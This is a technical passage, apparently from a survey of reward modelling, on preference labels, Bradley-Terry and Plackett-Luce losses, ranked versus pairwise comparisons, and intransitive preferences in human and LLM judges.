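where s measures the smoothness of the reward and d is the number of dimensions in the embedding. With s = 2 and d = 10, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many labels. With d = 1,000, which is more like the embedding of a language model, it takes about 2²⁵¹ times as many. Reward models do work with tens of thousands of labels, so the rewards people care about must be much simpler than the theorem allows for, perhaps because they depend on only a few directions in the embedding.

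The proof also shows that lopsided comparisons make the order of two responses clear but give little information about the size of the gap between them. An error in a predicted probability p becomes an error in the gap about 1 / (p(1 − p)) times as large. That factor is 4 for an even match and 101 when one response wins 99% of the time.

### Settling for the right order

Sun and colleagues go on to argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities or gaps. Their weaker goal, order consistency, requires only that the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r put any two responses in the same order:

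( r̂(1) − r̂(2) ) · ( r(1) − r(2) ) > 0

The learned reward can then be any increasing function of the true one. They say this is enough for tasks such as picking the best of several samples, but not for training with a KL penalty, where the gaps between rewards also matter.

Nobody can check the order against the true reward, so the practical target is agreement with the labels. The paper proves that high agreement with good labels implies a mostly correct order. The model can misorder a pair only if it disagrees with the label or the label is wrong. If it agrees with 90% of labels, and 90% of labels are right, it orders at least 80% of pairs correctly. It may do better, because a model that averages over many noisy labels can be more accurate than the labels.

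This goal allows a simpler method than Bradley-Terry. One can split up the pairs, label each response a winner or a loser, and train an ordinary classifier to tell them apart, using its log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates the probability that a response beats a random rival, so it is similar to a learned Borda count. All responses to a prompt are compared with the same pool of rivals, so a perfect classifier would rank them in the right order. But each prompt has one winner and one loser, however good or bad its responses are, so the classifier has to learn what counts as good for each prompt. In the Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, anything that raises both scores equally cancels out.

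Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs. They sampled responses from six language models with two to eight billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's public datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards and used them to simulate annotators' labels. Each label was correct with probability σ(kΔ), where Δ is the gap in true reward and k is the annotator's skill, so close pairs were mislabeled more often. Depending on k, between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. The learned reward models were small networks or decision trees that took fixed embeddings as input, and each was judged by the quality of the response it picked out of 500.

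With 40,000 labels, the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers were less affected as errors increased. With skill fixed at k = 1, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. In a plain-language account of the work, Sun, Shen and Ton more modestly describe the two methods as comparable in most experiments.

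The classifiers' success is surprising because the simulated labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The cause must be how the models learn from limited data, not a false assumption about the annotators. The result may not carry over to standard reward models, whose training adjusts the whole language model rather than just a small network on top of it. Picking one response out of 500 also tests only the top of the order, so the experiments don't show which method ranks the other 499 better.

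### Comparing answers to different questions

If a reward model scores every text on one scale, annotators can also compare responses to different prompts, such as an answer about the sky and an answer about tax law. In their plain-language account, Sun and colleagues liken the usual same-prompt comparisons to young footballers playing only within their own city, which shows who is best in each city but not how the cities compare. Comparisons across prompts, like matches between cities, would fix the constants that same-prompt comparisons leave free.

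Sun and colleagues argue mainly that comparing responses to different prompts makes the labels more accurate. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs. If the true rewards for a prompt are normally distributed and k = 1, annotators label 67.5% of random pairs correctly when the standard deviation is 1, and 77.8% when it is 2. Sun and colleagues prove that pairs drawn from different prompts are at least as easy to label on average if the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and accuracy rises more and more slowly as the gap between the two rewards grows.

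In the experiments, reward models trained on such cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. To see why, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and varied which two they compared. When they compared the two middle-ranked responses, same-prompt labels often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt labels helped greatly. Cross-prompt labels added little when they compared the best and worst responses, but did no obvious harm. Randomly chosen pairs differed almost as little as the middle-ranked ones, which suggests that ordinary preference data have the same problem.

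Human annotators may not reproduce this benefit. The simulated annotator had a score for every response and could compare any two, but a person may have no good answer when asked whether a joke is better than a proof. If the reward model behind the simulation learned from same-prompt pairs, as most do, then its training labels didn't determine how it scores responses to one prompt relative to responses to another. Some cross-prompt labels will also reflect which question was easier to answer well, which doesn't help order the responses to either prompt. Comparing responses to the same prompt that differ more in quality may be a cheaper way to get more accurate labels.

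## What does a full ranking teach that separate pairs do not?

A full ranking of the four answers about the blue sky settles all six pairs, while a label that names only the best answer settles three. That label has four possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, while a full ranking is one of 24 possible orders and carries at most 4.6 bits. Six people who each judge a different pair also settle all six, but their judgments can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and only 24 of those match a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

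### From the best of four to rankings of nine

OpenAI's early work on RLHF used both kinds of label. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Their annotators picked the best of four texts, because showing four instead of two spreads the cost of reading the prompt over more responses. If the annotator picks response b, the loss is

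−log( exp(r_b) / Σ exp(r_i) )

where the sum runs over all four responses. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, which must be a slip, because minimising it as printed would favour the rejected texts.) The labels were noisy. The researchers agreed with one another on the best of four about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired annotators only 38% of the time on style and 46% on summaries.

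By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI had moved to full rankings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The researchers split each ranking into its pairs and trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over those pairs.

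Shuffling the pairs from all prompts together made the reward model overfit within a single pass over the data. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model was in effect training on it eight times. Processing all the pairs from one ranking together fixed this. It also saved computation, since the network could score each of the nine responses once and reuse the scores for all 36 pairs.

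The overfitting suggests that 36 pairs from one ranking aren't 36 independent judgments. If the annotator ranks A above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots from preferences, notes that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards its joint structure. Working out the effect of losing that structure requires a probability model of the whole ranking.

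### A ranking as a series of choices

The usual model of a full ranking is Plackett-Luce, which takes its name from work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. Each time, the probability of picking a response is proportional to its strength, exp(r), where r is its reward.

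Leave out D, and suppose that A, B and C have scores 2, 1 and 0. The probability of the ranking ABC is then

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

For K responses listed from best to worst, the general formula is

P(1, 2, …, K) = ∏ exp(r_k) / ( exp(r_k) + exp(r_{k+1}) + … + exp(r_K) )

with one factor for each choice from k = 1 to K − 1. When K = 2 there is only one choice, and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

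The first factor is the probability that A comes top, and its negative logarithm is the best-only loss that Ziegler and colleagues used. A ranking includes this choice and also orders the remaining responses. In principle, best-only labels could also recover all three scores, because A would come first 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. But this would take many more labels, especially to separate the weaker responses.

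If one splits the ranking ABC into pairs, the Bradley-Terry probabilities are 0.731 for A over B, 0.731 for B over C and 0.881 for A over C. Their product is 0.471, close to 0.486 but not equal to it. The same calculation for all six rankings shows where the difference comes from:

| Ranking | Plackett-Luce | Product of the three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
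| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Total | 1 | 0.87 |

The products add up to only 0.87 because independent pairs can form cycles. The two possible cycles account for the remaining 0.13, even though a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

The second and third rows each swap two neighbours whose scores are one point apart, so their pair products are equal. But Plackett-Luce makes the swap at the top more likely, because A has to beat both rivals in a single choice to come first. This assumes that annotators rank from the top down. If they repeatedly discarded the worst response instead, the two probabilities would change places. Real annotators may do either, or follow no fixed order.

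Plackett-Luce and Bradley-Terry give the same probability for any single pair. A is ahead of C in the first three rankings in the table, and the probabilities of those rankings add up to 0.881, which is also the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats C. So if the Plackett-Luce model is right, training on the split pairs aims at the correct scores.

### How many comparisons is a ranking worth?

Splitting a ranking can still waste information, and one can calculate how much using Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a label determines the scores. If the Plackett-Luce model holds and the responses are about equally good, choosing the best of m responses gives as much information as 2(m − 1)/m independent comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. That is 1.5 comparisons for the best of four, 1.33 for three and 1 for two. A ranking of four consists of those three choices, so it is worth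 about 3.8 independent comparisons, although it splits into 6 pairs.

| Responses | Pairs in the ranking | Worth of a best-only label | Worth of a ranking, Plackett-Luce loss | Worth of a ranking, split into pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs keeps nearly all of its extra information. To match the precision of the Plackett-Luce loss, a developer who splits rankings needs about 6% more rankings when each has four responses and 14% more when each has nine. Keeping only the annotator's top choice loses far more information, and that label never gives more information than two comparisons, however many responses the annotator reads.

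The figures also suggest a flaw in the InstructGPT loss. It averages over the pairs in each ranking, so a ranking of nine responses gets the same weight as a ranking of four, although it holds three times as much information. Summing over the pairs would overcorrect, since the ranking of nine would then get six times the weight.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove the general result in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as when developers train only the last layer of a reward model. Under these assumptions, the estimates from both the pairwise loss and the Plackett-Luce loss approach the true weights as the number of rankings grows, but the Plackett-Luce estimates eventually have smaller error. In simulations with three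 features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the Plackett-Luce loss was more accurate as the data grew, and its advantage was larger with nine responses than with four.

Their guarantees for a limited number of rankings seem to favor split pairs, since the error bound for the Plackett-Luce loss contains a factor of K² that the bound for split pairs lacks. They think the extra factor comes from a loose proof, which is plausible given the simulations. They also restrict the theory to short rankings, citing advice that people should compare no more than seven options at once, although InstructGPT's annotators sometimes compared nine.

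More accurate scores don't guarantee a better policy, however. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best possible reward on average, however many comparisons one collects. A response that annotators rarely compared can get too high a score by luck, and the policy then chooses it. The remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before choosing. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a rough version of pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to the kind of text annotators judged. Rankings don't remove the need for pessimism, since the same responses can be rare in them too.

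### Do longer rankings save samples?

Until recently, the theory gave no reason to prefer longer rankings, and some of its guarantees got worse as rankings grew. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove the first guarantee that improves. In their setting, the learner chooses which responses the annotator ranks in each round. If there are T rounds, K responses per round and d features, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most about

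d / √(T · K)

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Going from pairs to rankings of eight therefore halves the bound, or gives the same bound with a quarter of the rounds.

The guarantee depends only on the total number of responses annotators read, which is 800 for both 100 rankings of eight and 400 pairs. It therefore doesn't show that a response teaches more in a long ranking than in a pair, but it may understate the value of long rankings. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about d / (K√T), which would allow a ranking of eight to be worth as many as 16 pairs instead of 4. By the Fisher information calculation above, it is worth 10.6 pairs when the responses are about equally good.

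### Near-copies and irrelevant alternatives

All these gains depend on the Plackett-Luce model being right, and one of its assumptions is hard to believe. This assumption, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the odds of picking A over B are exp(r_A − r_B) whatever other responses are available. A scalar reward model depends on something like it, because it scores each response separately.

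Near-copies break the assumption. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, A beats B 73% of the time. If we add A*, a paraphrase of A that also scores 2, Plackett-Luce predicts that B comes first only 16% of the time, down from 27%, because A and A* can each beat it. But if A is a full explanation of Rayleigh scattering and B only mentions it, adding a second version of the explanation won't change the mind of someone who prefers B.

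Suppose annotators do behave this way. They put both explanations above B 73% of the time and below it 27% of the time, and toss a coin to order the explanations. The estimated gap between A and B now depends on how one uses their labels:

- Fitting best-only labels gives a gap of 0.31, because A and A* split the first places between them.
- Fitting full rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss gives 1.33.
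- Splitting the rankings into pairs gives 1, the same gap as when annotators compare A and B alone.

Splitting a ranking into pairs works better when some responses are near-copies, because it uses only how often each response beats each of the others, and those frequencies still fit the Bradley-Terry model. This matters in RLHF because a policy often generates several similar responses to the same prompt. The Plackett-Luce loss is more efficient if its assumptions hold, but the gain is small for short rankings and could easily be less than the error from near-copies.

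*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives a more extreme example. It proves that ranking K responses at once can greatly reduce the number of queries. The proof fills the list with K/2 copies of the same pair, so under the Plackett-Luce model one ranking gives K/2 independent comparisons of the two responses. The paper acknowledges that this may be an artifact of that model, since a real person would not judge the same pair independently each time.

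### No absolute scale

A ranking of many responses does not show how good they are in absolute terms. Adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of each Plackett-Luce factor by the same amount, so the probability of the ranking stays the same, as it does for a pair in the Bradley-Terry model. InstructGPT's developers therefore had to set the zero point separately, by shifting the rewards so that responses written by annotators averaged zero.

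*ResponseRank* (2025) adds a fixed zero to the Plackett-Luce model, but for a different purpose. The method ranks comparisons instead of responses, according to how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. It can estimate this strength from response times, since a quick decision suggests a clear preference. Each comparison's score is the gap between the winner's and loser's scores. A dummy item with a score of zero goes at the bottom of the ranking, which encourages the model to keep every gap positive. A zero here means that two responses are equally good, which doesn't determine whether either of them is good.

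### Ranked lists in robot control

The choice between the losses in practice depends on experiments, and their results conflict. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested their method, LiRE, on simulated robot arms that do tasks such as pressing buttons and opening drawers. LiRE uses ordinary comparisons between two clips of behaviour to insert each new clip into a ranked list. The reward model then trains on every pair in the list, so each comparison yields about 11 training pairs.

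With 500 comparisons, robots trained with LiRE succeeded 75% of the time on average over eight tasks, against 54% for robots trained on 500 separate pairs. Both figures come from a variant of Bradley-Terry that uses the strength p as the reward instead of its logarithm, which widens the gaps among the best clips. With the standard version, success was 46% with LiRE and 40% with separate pairs. A program labelled the comparisons in these tests using the true reward, so the labels were always consistent, which favours a method that infers many pairs from a few. In a small test on a single task, a human annotator, one of the researchers, gave 200 labels for each method, and success was 91% with LiRE and 43% with separate pairs.

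Those results show that a reward model can learn more from ranked lists than from scattered pairs, even when the loss treats each list as a set of pairs. When Choi and colleagues replaced the pairwise loss with a listwise loss on the same kind of list, average success fell from 75% to 67%. With 1,000 comparisons, it fell from 83% to 70%. The pairwise loss did better on five of the eight tasks in the first case and on six with 1,000 comparisons.

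This is only weak evidence against the Plackett-Luce loss. With 500 comparisons, a single task accounts for nearly all of the difference, and average success on the other seven is 74% with either loss. The listwise loss also wasn't the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, because the researchers thought computing it over every possible ranking would take too much computation. They used only the probability that each clip comes first, and trained the model to match targets based on evenly spaced scores, so the targets contain gaps that no annotator reported.

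### Training the policy directly on rankings

A developer can also train the policy on rankings without a separate reward model. One starts from the formula for the KL-regularised optimum and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + C(x)

The constant C(x) depends on a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in both the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce formulas, which depend only on differences between scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, can therefore skip the reward model. It treats the first term as the response's score and adjusts the policy until those scores fit the preference labels.

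The DPO paper mentions a Plackett-Luce version for rankings but doesn't test it. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) test it in *LiPO*, along with several other losses. They argue that a weakness of both the pairwise and Plackett-Luce losses is that they use only the order of the responses. If three responses have quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, training with either loss treats them exactly as if the labels were 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49.

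Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, is the DPO loss summed over all pairs in the list, with each pair i, j weighted by

| 2^ψ_i − 2^ψ_j | · | 1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j) |

where ψ is a response's quality label and τ is its position when one sorts the list by the policy's current scores. The first part gives more weight to pairs that differ clearly in quality, and the second to pairs that involve the top of the list. If the policy already has both example lists in the right order, the pair of best and worst responses gets about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second. Within the first list, the top two responses get about four times as much weight as the bottom two.

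Liu and colleagues trained a policy with 770 million parameters on summaries and dialogue, using up to eight responses per prompt. Both versions of DPO improved when trained on lists instead of single pairs, and LiPO-λ improved more and kept improving as the lists grew. To build the lists, a larger model compared every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's label was its average probability of winning, which is a Borda count. The ranking therefore added no information beyond the pairwise comparisons, and the advantage of LiPO-λ over ordinary DPO on the same lists must come from how it weights the pairs. The researchers also used the labelling model to choose which version of each trained policy to keep, so the policies may partly have learned that model's quirks.

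### When only part of the order is known

A full ranking can include comparisons that nobody has good reason to make. Suppose three programs are run on three tests. The first passes tests 1 and 2, the second passes only test 3, and the third passes only test 1. The first is clearly better than the third, since it also passes test 2. Ranking by the number of tests passed would put the first above the second too, but the second passes a test that the first fails.

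*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Plackett-Luce model to learn only from the clear comparisons. Its method, POLPO, uses the same scores as DPO and adds up the probabilities of all the rankings that fit the test results. If the tests establish only that the first of three programs ranks above the third, three rankings fit. Their total probability is σ(s₁ − s₃), where s₁ and s₃ are the scores of the first and third programs. The second program's score cancels, so training neither rewards nor penalises it.

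A label that identifies only the best response fits the same scheme. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, "A is best" is consistent with the rankings ABC and ACB. Their probabilities add up to 0.486 + 0.179 = 0.665, which is the first Plackett-Luce factor. Multiplying the separate probabilities of A over B and A over C would give 0.644.

In one experiment, a small policy had to fill in a program for FizzBuzz, a children's game in which multiples of two chosen numbers are replaced by words. Each program was tested on every number from 1 to 60. In all five runs on each of three versions of the game, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program, after about 100,000 attempts on average. GRPO never did so within 512,000 attempts when only a fully correct program earned a reward. When the reward was the share of tests passed, GRPO succeeded in three of the five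 runs on two versions and in one of the five on the other.

In the version with the numbers 3 and 11, after about 154,000 attempts, GRPO with the second reward passed 98% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling 33, the only multiple of both numbers up to 60. POLPO's chance was 99%. A variant of POLPO that ranked programs by the share of tests passed was slower on two versions of the game and failed in two of five runs on the third. Both used the same kind of loss, so leaving doubtful comparisons out of the order helped.

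Yamashita and colleagues also trained language models on two sets of programming problems, MBPP and APPS. POLPO produced more fully correct programs than GRPO with either reward. It also beat a baseline that applied the DPO loss separately to each clear comparison, which is the most direct evidence here that modelling comparisons jointly can help. But the APPS result comes from a single training run.

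## Are preferences consistent enough to be put in one order?

Sorting responses from best to worst makes sense only if the comparisons behind the order are transitive, at least on average. Statisticians distinguish two forms of this requirement. Suppose A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A also beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires

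P(A over C) ≥ max( P(A over B), P(B over C) )

so A must beat C at least as often as it beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because the first two win rates determine the third. In the earlier example, A won 80% of its comparisons with B, and B won 70% of its comparisons with C. Weak transitivity then allows A any win rate of 50% or more against C, strong transitivity allows 80% or more, and Bradley-Terry allows only 90%. The observed 60% satisfies the weak form and violates the strong one.

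Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an exact test for Bradley-Terry. The test adds up the log-odds of each win rate p, log( p / (1 − p) ), around a loop such as A over B, B over C, C over A. Scores that reproduce every win rate exist if and only if the sum is zero for every loop. In the example, the sum is 1.39 + 0.85 − 0.41 = 1.83, so no such scores exist.

### Noise, disagreement and stable cycles

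Some cycles come only from random errors in judgment. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, judging each pair once produces a cycle 13% of the time. Judging each pair nine times and taking the majority cuts that to 0.6%, if the errors are independent.

Other cycles come from combining people who are each perfectly consistent. Suppose three annotators rank the first three answers about the blue sky. One wants a true explanation, one wants brevity, and one wants plain words:

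| Annotator wants | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true explanation | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Brevity | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Plain words | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | None | A | B | C |

Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Hiring a hundred annotators with each ranking wouldn't help, because each majority would still be two to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, from voting theory. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with three or more annotators and under certain models of how people rank, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. But if three annotators rank three responses completely at random, the chance of a cyclic majority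 is only 1 in 18, and real annotators agree more than that. A cycle among the worst responses also does no harm to best-of-N, which uses only the top response.

A single judge who uses different criteria for different pairs can produce a cycle of preferences that persists when the questions are repeated. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) gives the example of an annotator who prefers sentence A to B and B to C because of their grammar, but prefers C to A because C is more fluent.

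### What a scalar reward model learns from inconsistent labels

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every response wins half of its comparisons overall, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 nats per comparison, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. A model that knew the true win rates would have a loss of

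−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.611

More data can't close this gap. If the three responses form a GRPO group, their equal scores also give the policy no learning signal, even though the annotators clearly prefer one response in every pair.

Milder inconsistencies can do more damage, as an example from Xing's paper shows. A judge's considered order is A, B, C, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others. A therefore beats B only 60% of the time, and C only 60%, while B beats C 88% of the time. There is no cycle, and A wins both match-ups. However, B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first, and best-of-N would wrongly return B instead of A.

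### How often LLM judges contradict themselves

LLM judges are the easiest to test because researchers can ask them about every pair. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took three language models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval and had a judge compare every pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the verdicts were intransitive for between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions, and the rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give.

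Much of this inconsistency comes from position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions when the answers were swapped. But position bias isn't the only cause, because GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where swapping the answers changed none of its verdicts.

Later studies report widely different rates. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted groups of four responses that contained any cycle. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had JEV, a pairwise judging model, compare every pair among 80 responses from political science research.

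| Study | Judge | Unit | Share with a cycle | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Three responses | 4.0–8.5% | 25% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | Three responses | 4.7% | 25% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | Three responses | 15.3% | 25% |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | JEV | Three responses | 0.8% | 25% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Four responses | 5.0% | 63% |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Four responses | 8.2% | 63% |

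The rates depend on how similar the responses are, so they can't be used to rank the judges. They also depend on the definition of transitivity. In JEV's results, weak transitivity held in 98% of the triples tested, but strong transitivity held in only 80%.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, designed a test that separates noise from stable inconsistency, which none of these counts does. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, city populations, isotope half-lives, and people a runaway car might hit, taken from the Moral Machine experiment. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

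For each triple of items, the researchers measured how far the win rate of the strongest over the weakest fell short of what strong transitivity requires. Noise alone produces some shortfall, so they estimated how much to expect from it. They fitted a curve that predicts each win rate from the gap between two items' Borda counts, constrained only so that a larger gap never predicts a lower win rate, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every case, even when they held the prompt and the order of presentation fixed.

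The excess was real but usually small. It was about three percentage points or less in half of the 27 combinations of model and task that the paper lists with these controls, although it reached nine points for one model on the Moral Machine questions. The test also checks for strong transitivity, which preferences can fail without forming a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues argue that each model mixes several consistent orders and draws on one of them each time it answers. In most cases, a mixture of Bradley-Terry models predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single one. Xing's example suggests another explanation. A judge with only one order would also fail the test if some differences were harder to notice than others.

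The mixture can also reflect mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third in two of its fitted orders and 41st in its main one. Removing that inconsistency loses nothing because city populations have a correct order, but removing inconsistency on moral questions may discard one of several reasonable views.

### Evidence from people

Counts of cycles in human labels are scarce, partly because most preference datasets compare each response only once and so can't contain any.

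In *Cheems*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) collected preference data for a Chinese benchmark of reward models. For each of 2,492 prompts, annotators compared five responses three at a time, with different annotators handling different triples. An algorithm then found cycles and treated the responses in each cycle as tied. About 71% of all pairs ended up with a definite order. The other 29% include ordinary ties as well as merged cycles, so 29% is only a rough upper limit on the share of pairs that cycles left without an order.

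Xing measured the size of the cyclic part of human votes instead of counting cycles. The method splits the log-odds into a part that scores can produce and a cyclic remainder. In the example with win rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, scores of 1.01, 0.24 and 0 for A, B and C fit the log-odds as closely as possible. The remainder is 0.61 in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A. This cyclic part makes up 40% of the sum of the squared log-odds.

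In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena on 32 language models, the cyclic part made up 4.2%. Noise alone would produce 2.5% on average, and fewer than 1% of simulated datasets with no true cyclic part reached 4.2%. So human votes do contain a small part that no set of scores can represent. The votes also pool many people and prompts, which can create cycles that no individual would endorse.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found a different violation in a much larger set of 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. They attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this improved the predicted odds but barely changed the leaderboard order.

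Disagreement between people is easier to see on moral questions. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine experiment. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, represents a preference for sparing children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, represents a preference for sparing doctors and executives instead. A single ranking would mostly reflect the first preference and hide the second.

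### Repairing the labels

If cycles are mostly errors, it makes sense to remove the verdicts that cause them. Liu and colleagues do this during policy training. Their method looks for the smallest set of verdicts whose removal leaves no cycles, then uses each response's remaining wins minus losses as its reward. Suppose a judge compares four responses, A, B, C and D, where D is a non-answer. It prefers A to B and C, B to C and D, and C to D, but it also prefers D to A. Every cycle includes the verdict for D over A, and removing it leaves the order A, B, C, D. Counting wins with that verdict included would tie A with B and C with D.

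The repair is less convincing when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D. Any of the three judgments in the cycle could be the mistake, so the order of A, B and C depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. Wen and colleagues avoid inventing a preference by treating the three responses as tied.

The measured benefit is small. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, a 14-billion-parameter policy scored 52.9 when trained with the repaired rewards and 52.0 when trained with Elo ratings. Both scores have a margin of error of about 1.1 points.

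Researchers can also clean the data before training a judge. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed about 20% of an LLM judge's verdicts because they conflicted with a cycle-free order, then trained a smaller judge on the rest. The share of responses in at least one cycle fell from 64% to 51%. (These figures are far higher than the rates in the table because they count every response in any cycle within a large set.) Agreement with human annotators rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Consistency is a poor measure of accuracy, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

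*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) filters more selectively. If a label in a cycle contradicts a reward model aligned with human judgments, the method corrects the label or gives it less weight. The final model is still an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

### Models that can represent cycles

A pairwise preference model can represent any cycle, because it judges each pair afresh. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, get the same flexibility from a model that reads one response at a time. Their General Preference Model (GPM) gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds that i beats j are

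a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j

Swapping i and j reverses the sign, as it should. If b is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If a and b are instead the coordinates of three arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry predicted 50% for every pair in this cycle. When extended to enough numbers per response, this formula can fit any pattern of win rates. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) develops a similar idea for comparisons in general.

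Zhang and colleagues tested the model on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, against 50–63% for a Bradley-Terry model. This result confirms the mathematics, since a scalar model can get at most two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right, but it doesn't show that real preferences contain cycles.

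On RewardBench, GPM raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. After three rounds of training, policies trained with GPM had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all four settings. But their responses were 17–65% longer, and their length-corrected win rates were lower in all four.

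GPM also has trouble representing a response that beats every response in a cycle. In the two-number version, an arrow beats only the arrows within the half-turn to one side of it. Three arrows 120 degrees apart never all fit within a half-turn, so no fourth response can beat all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that longer lists of numbers help with particular cycles, but that for any fixed length there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent such a winner.

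Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) adds an ordinary score, so the log-odds that i beats j become

( r_i − r_j ) + ( cyclic term from GPM )

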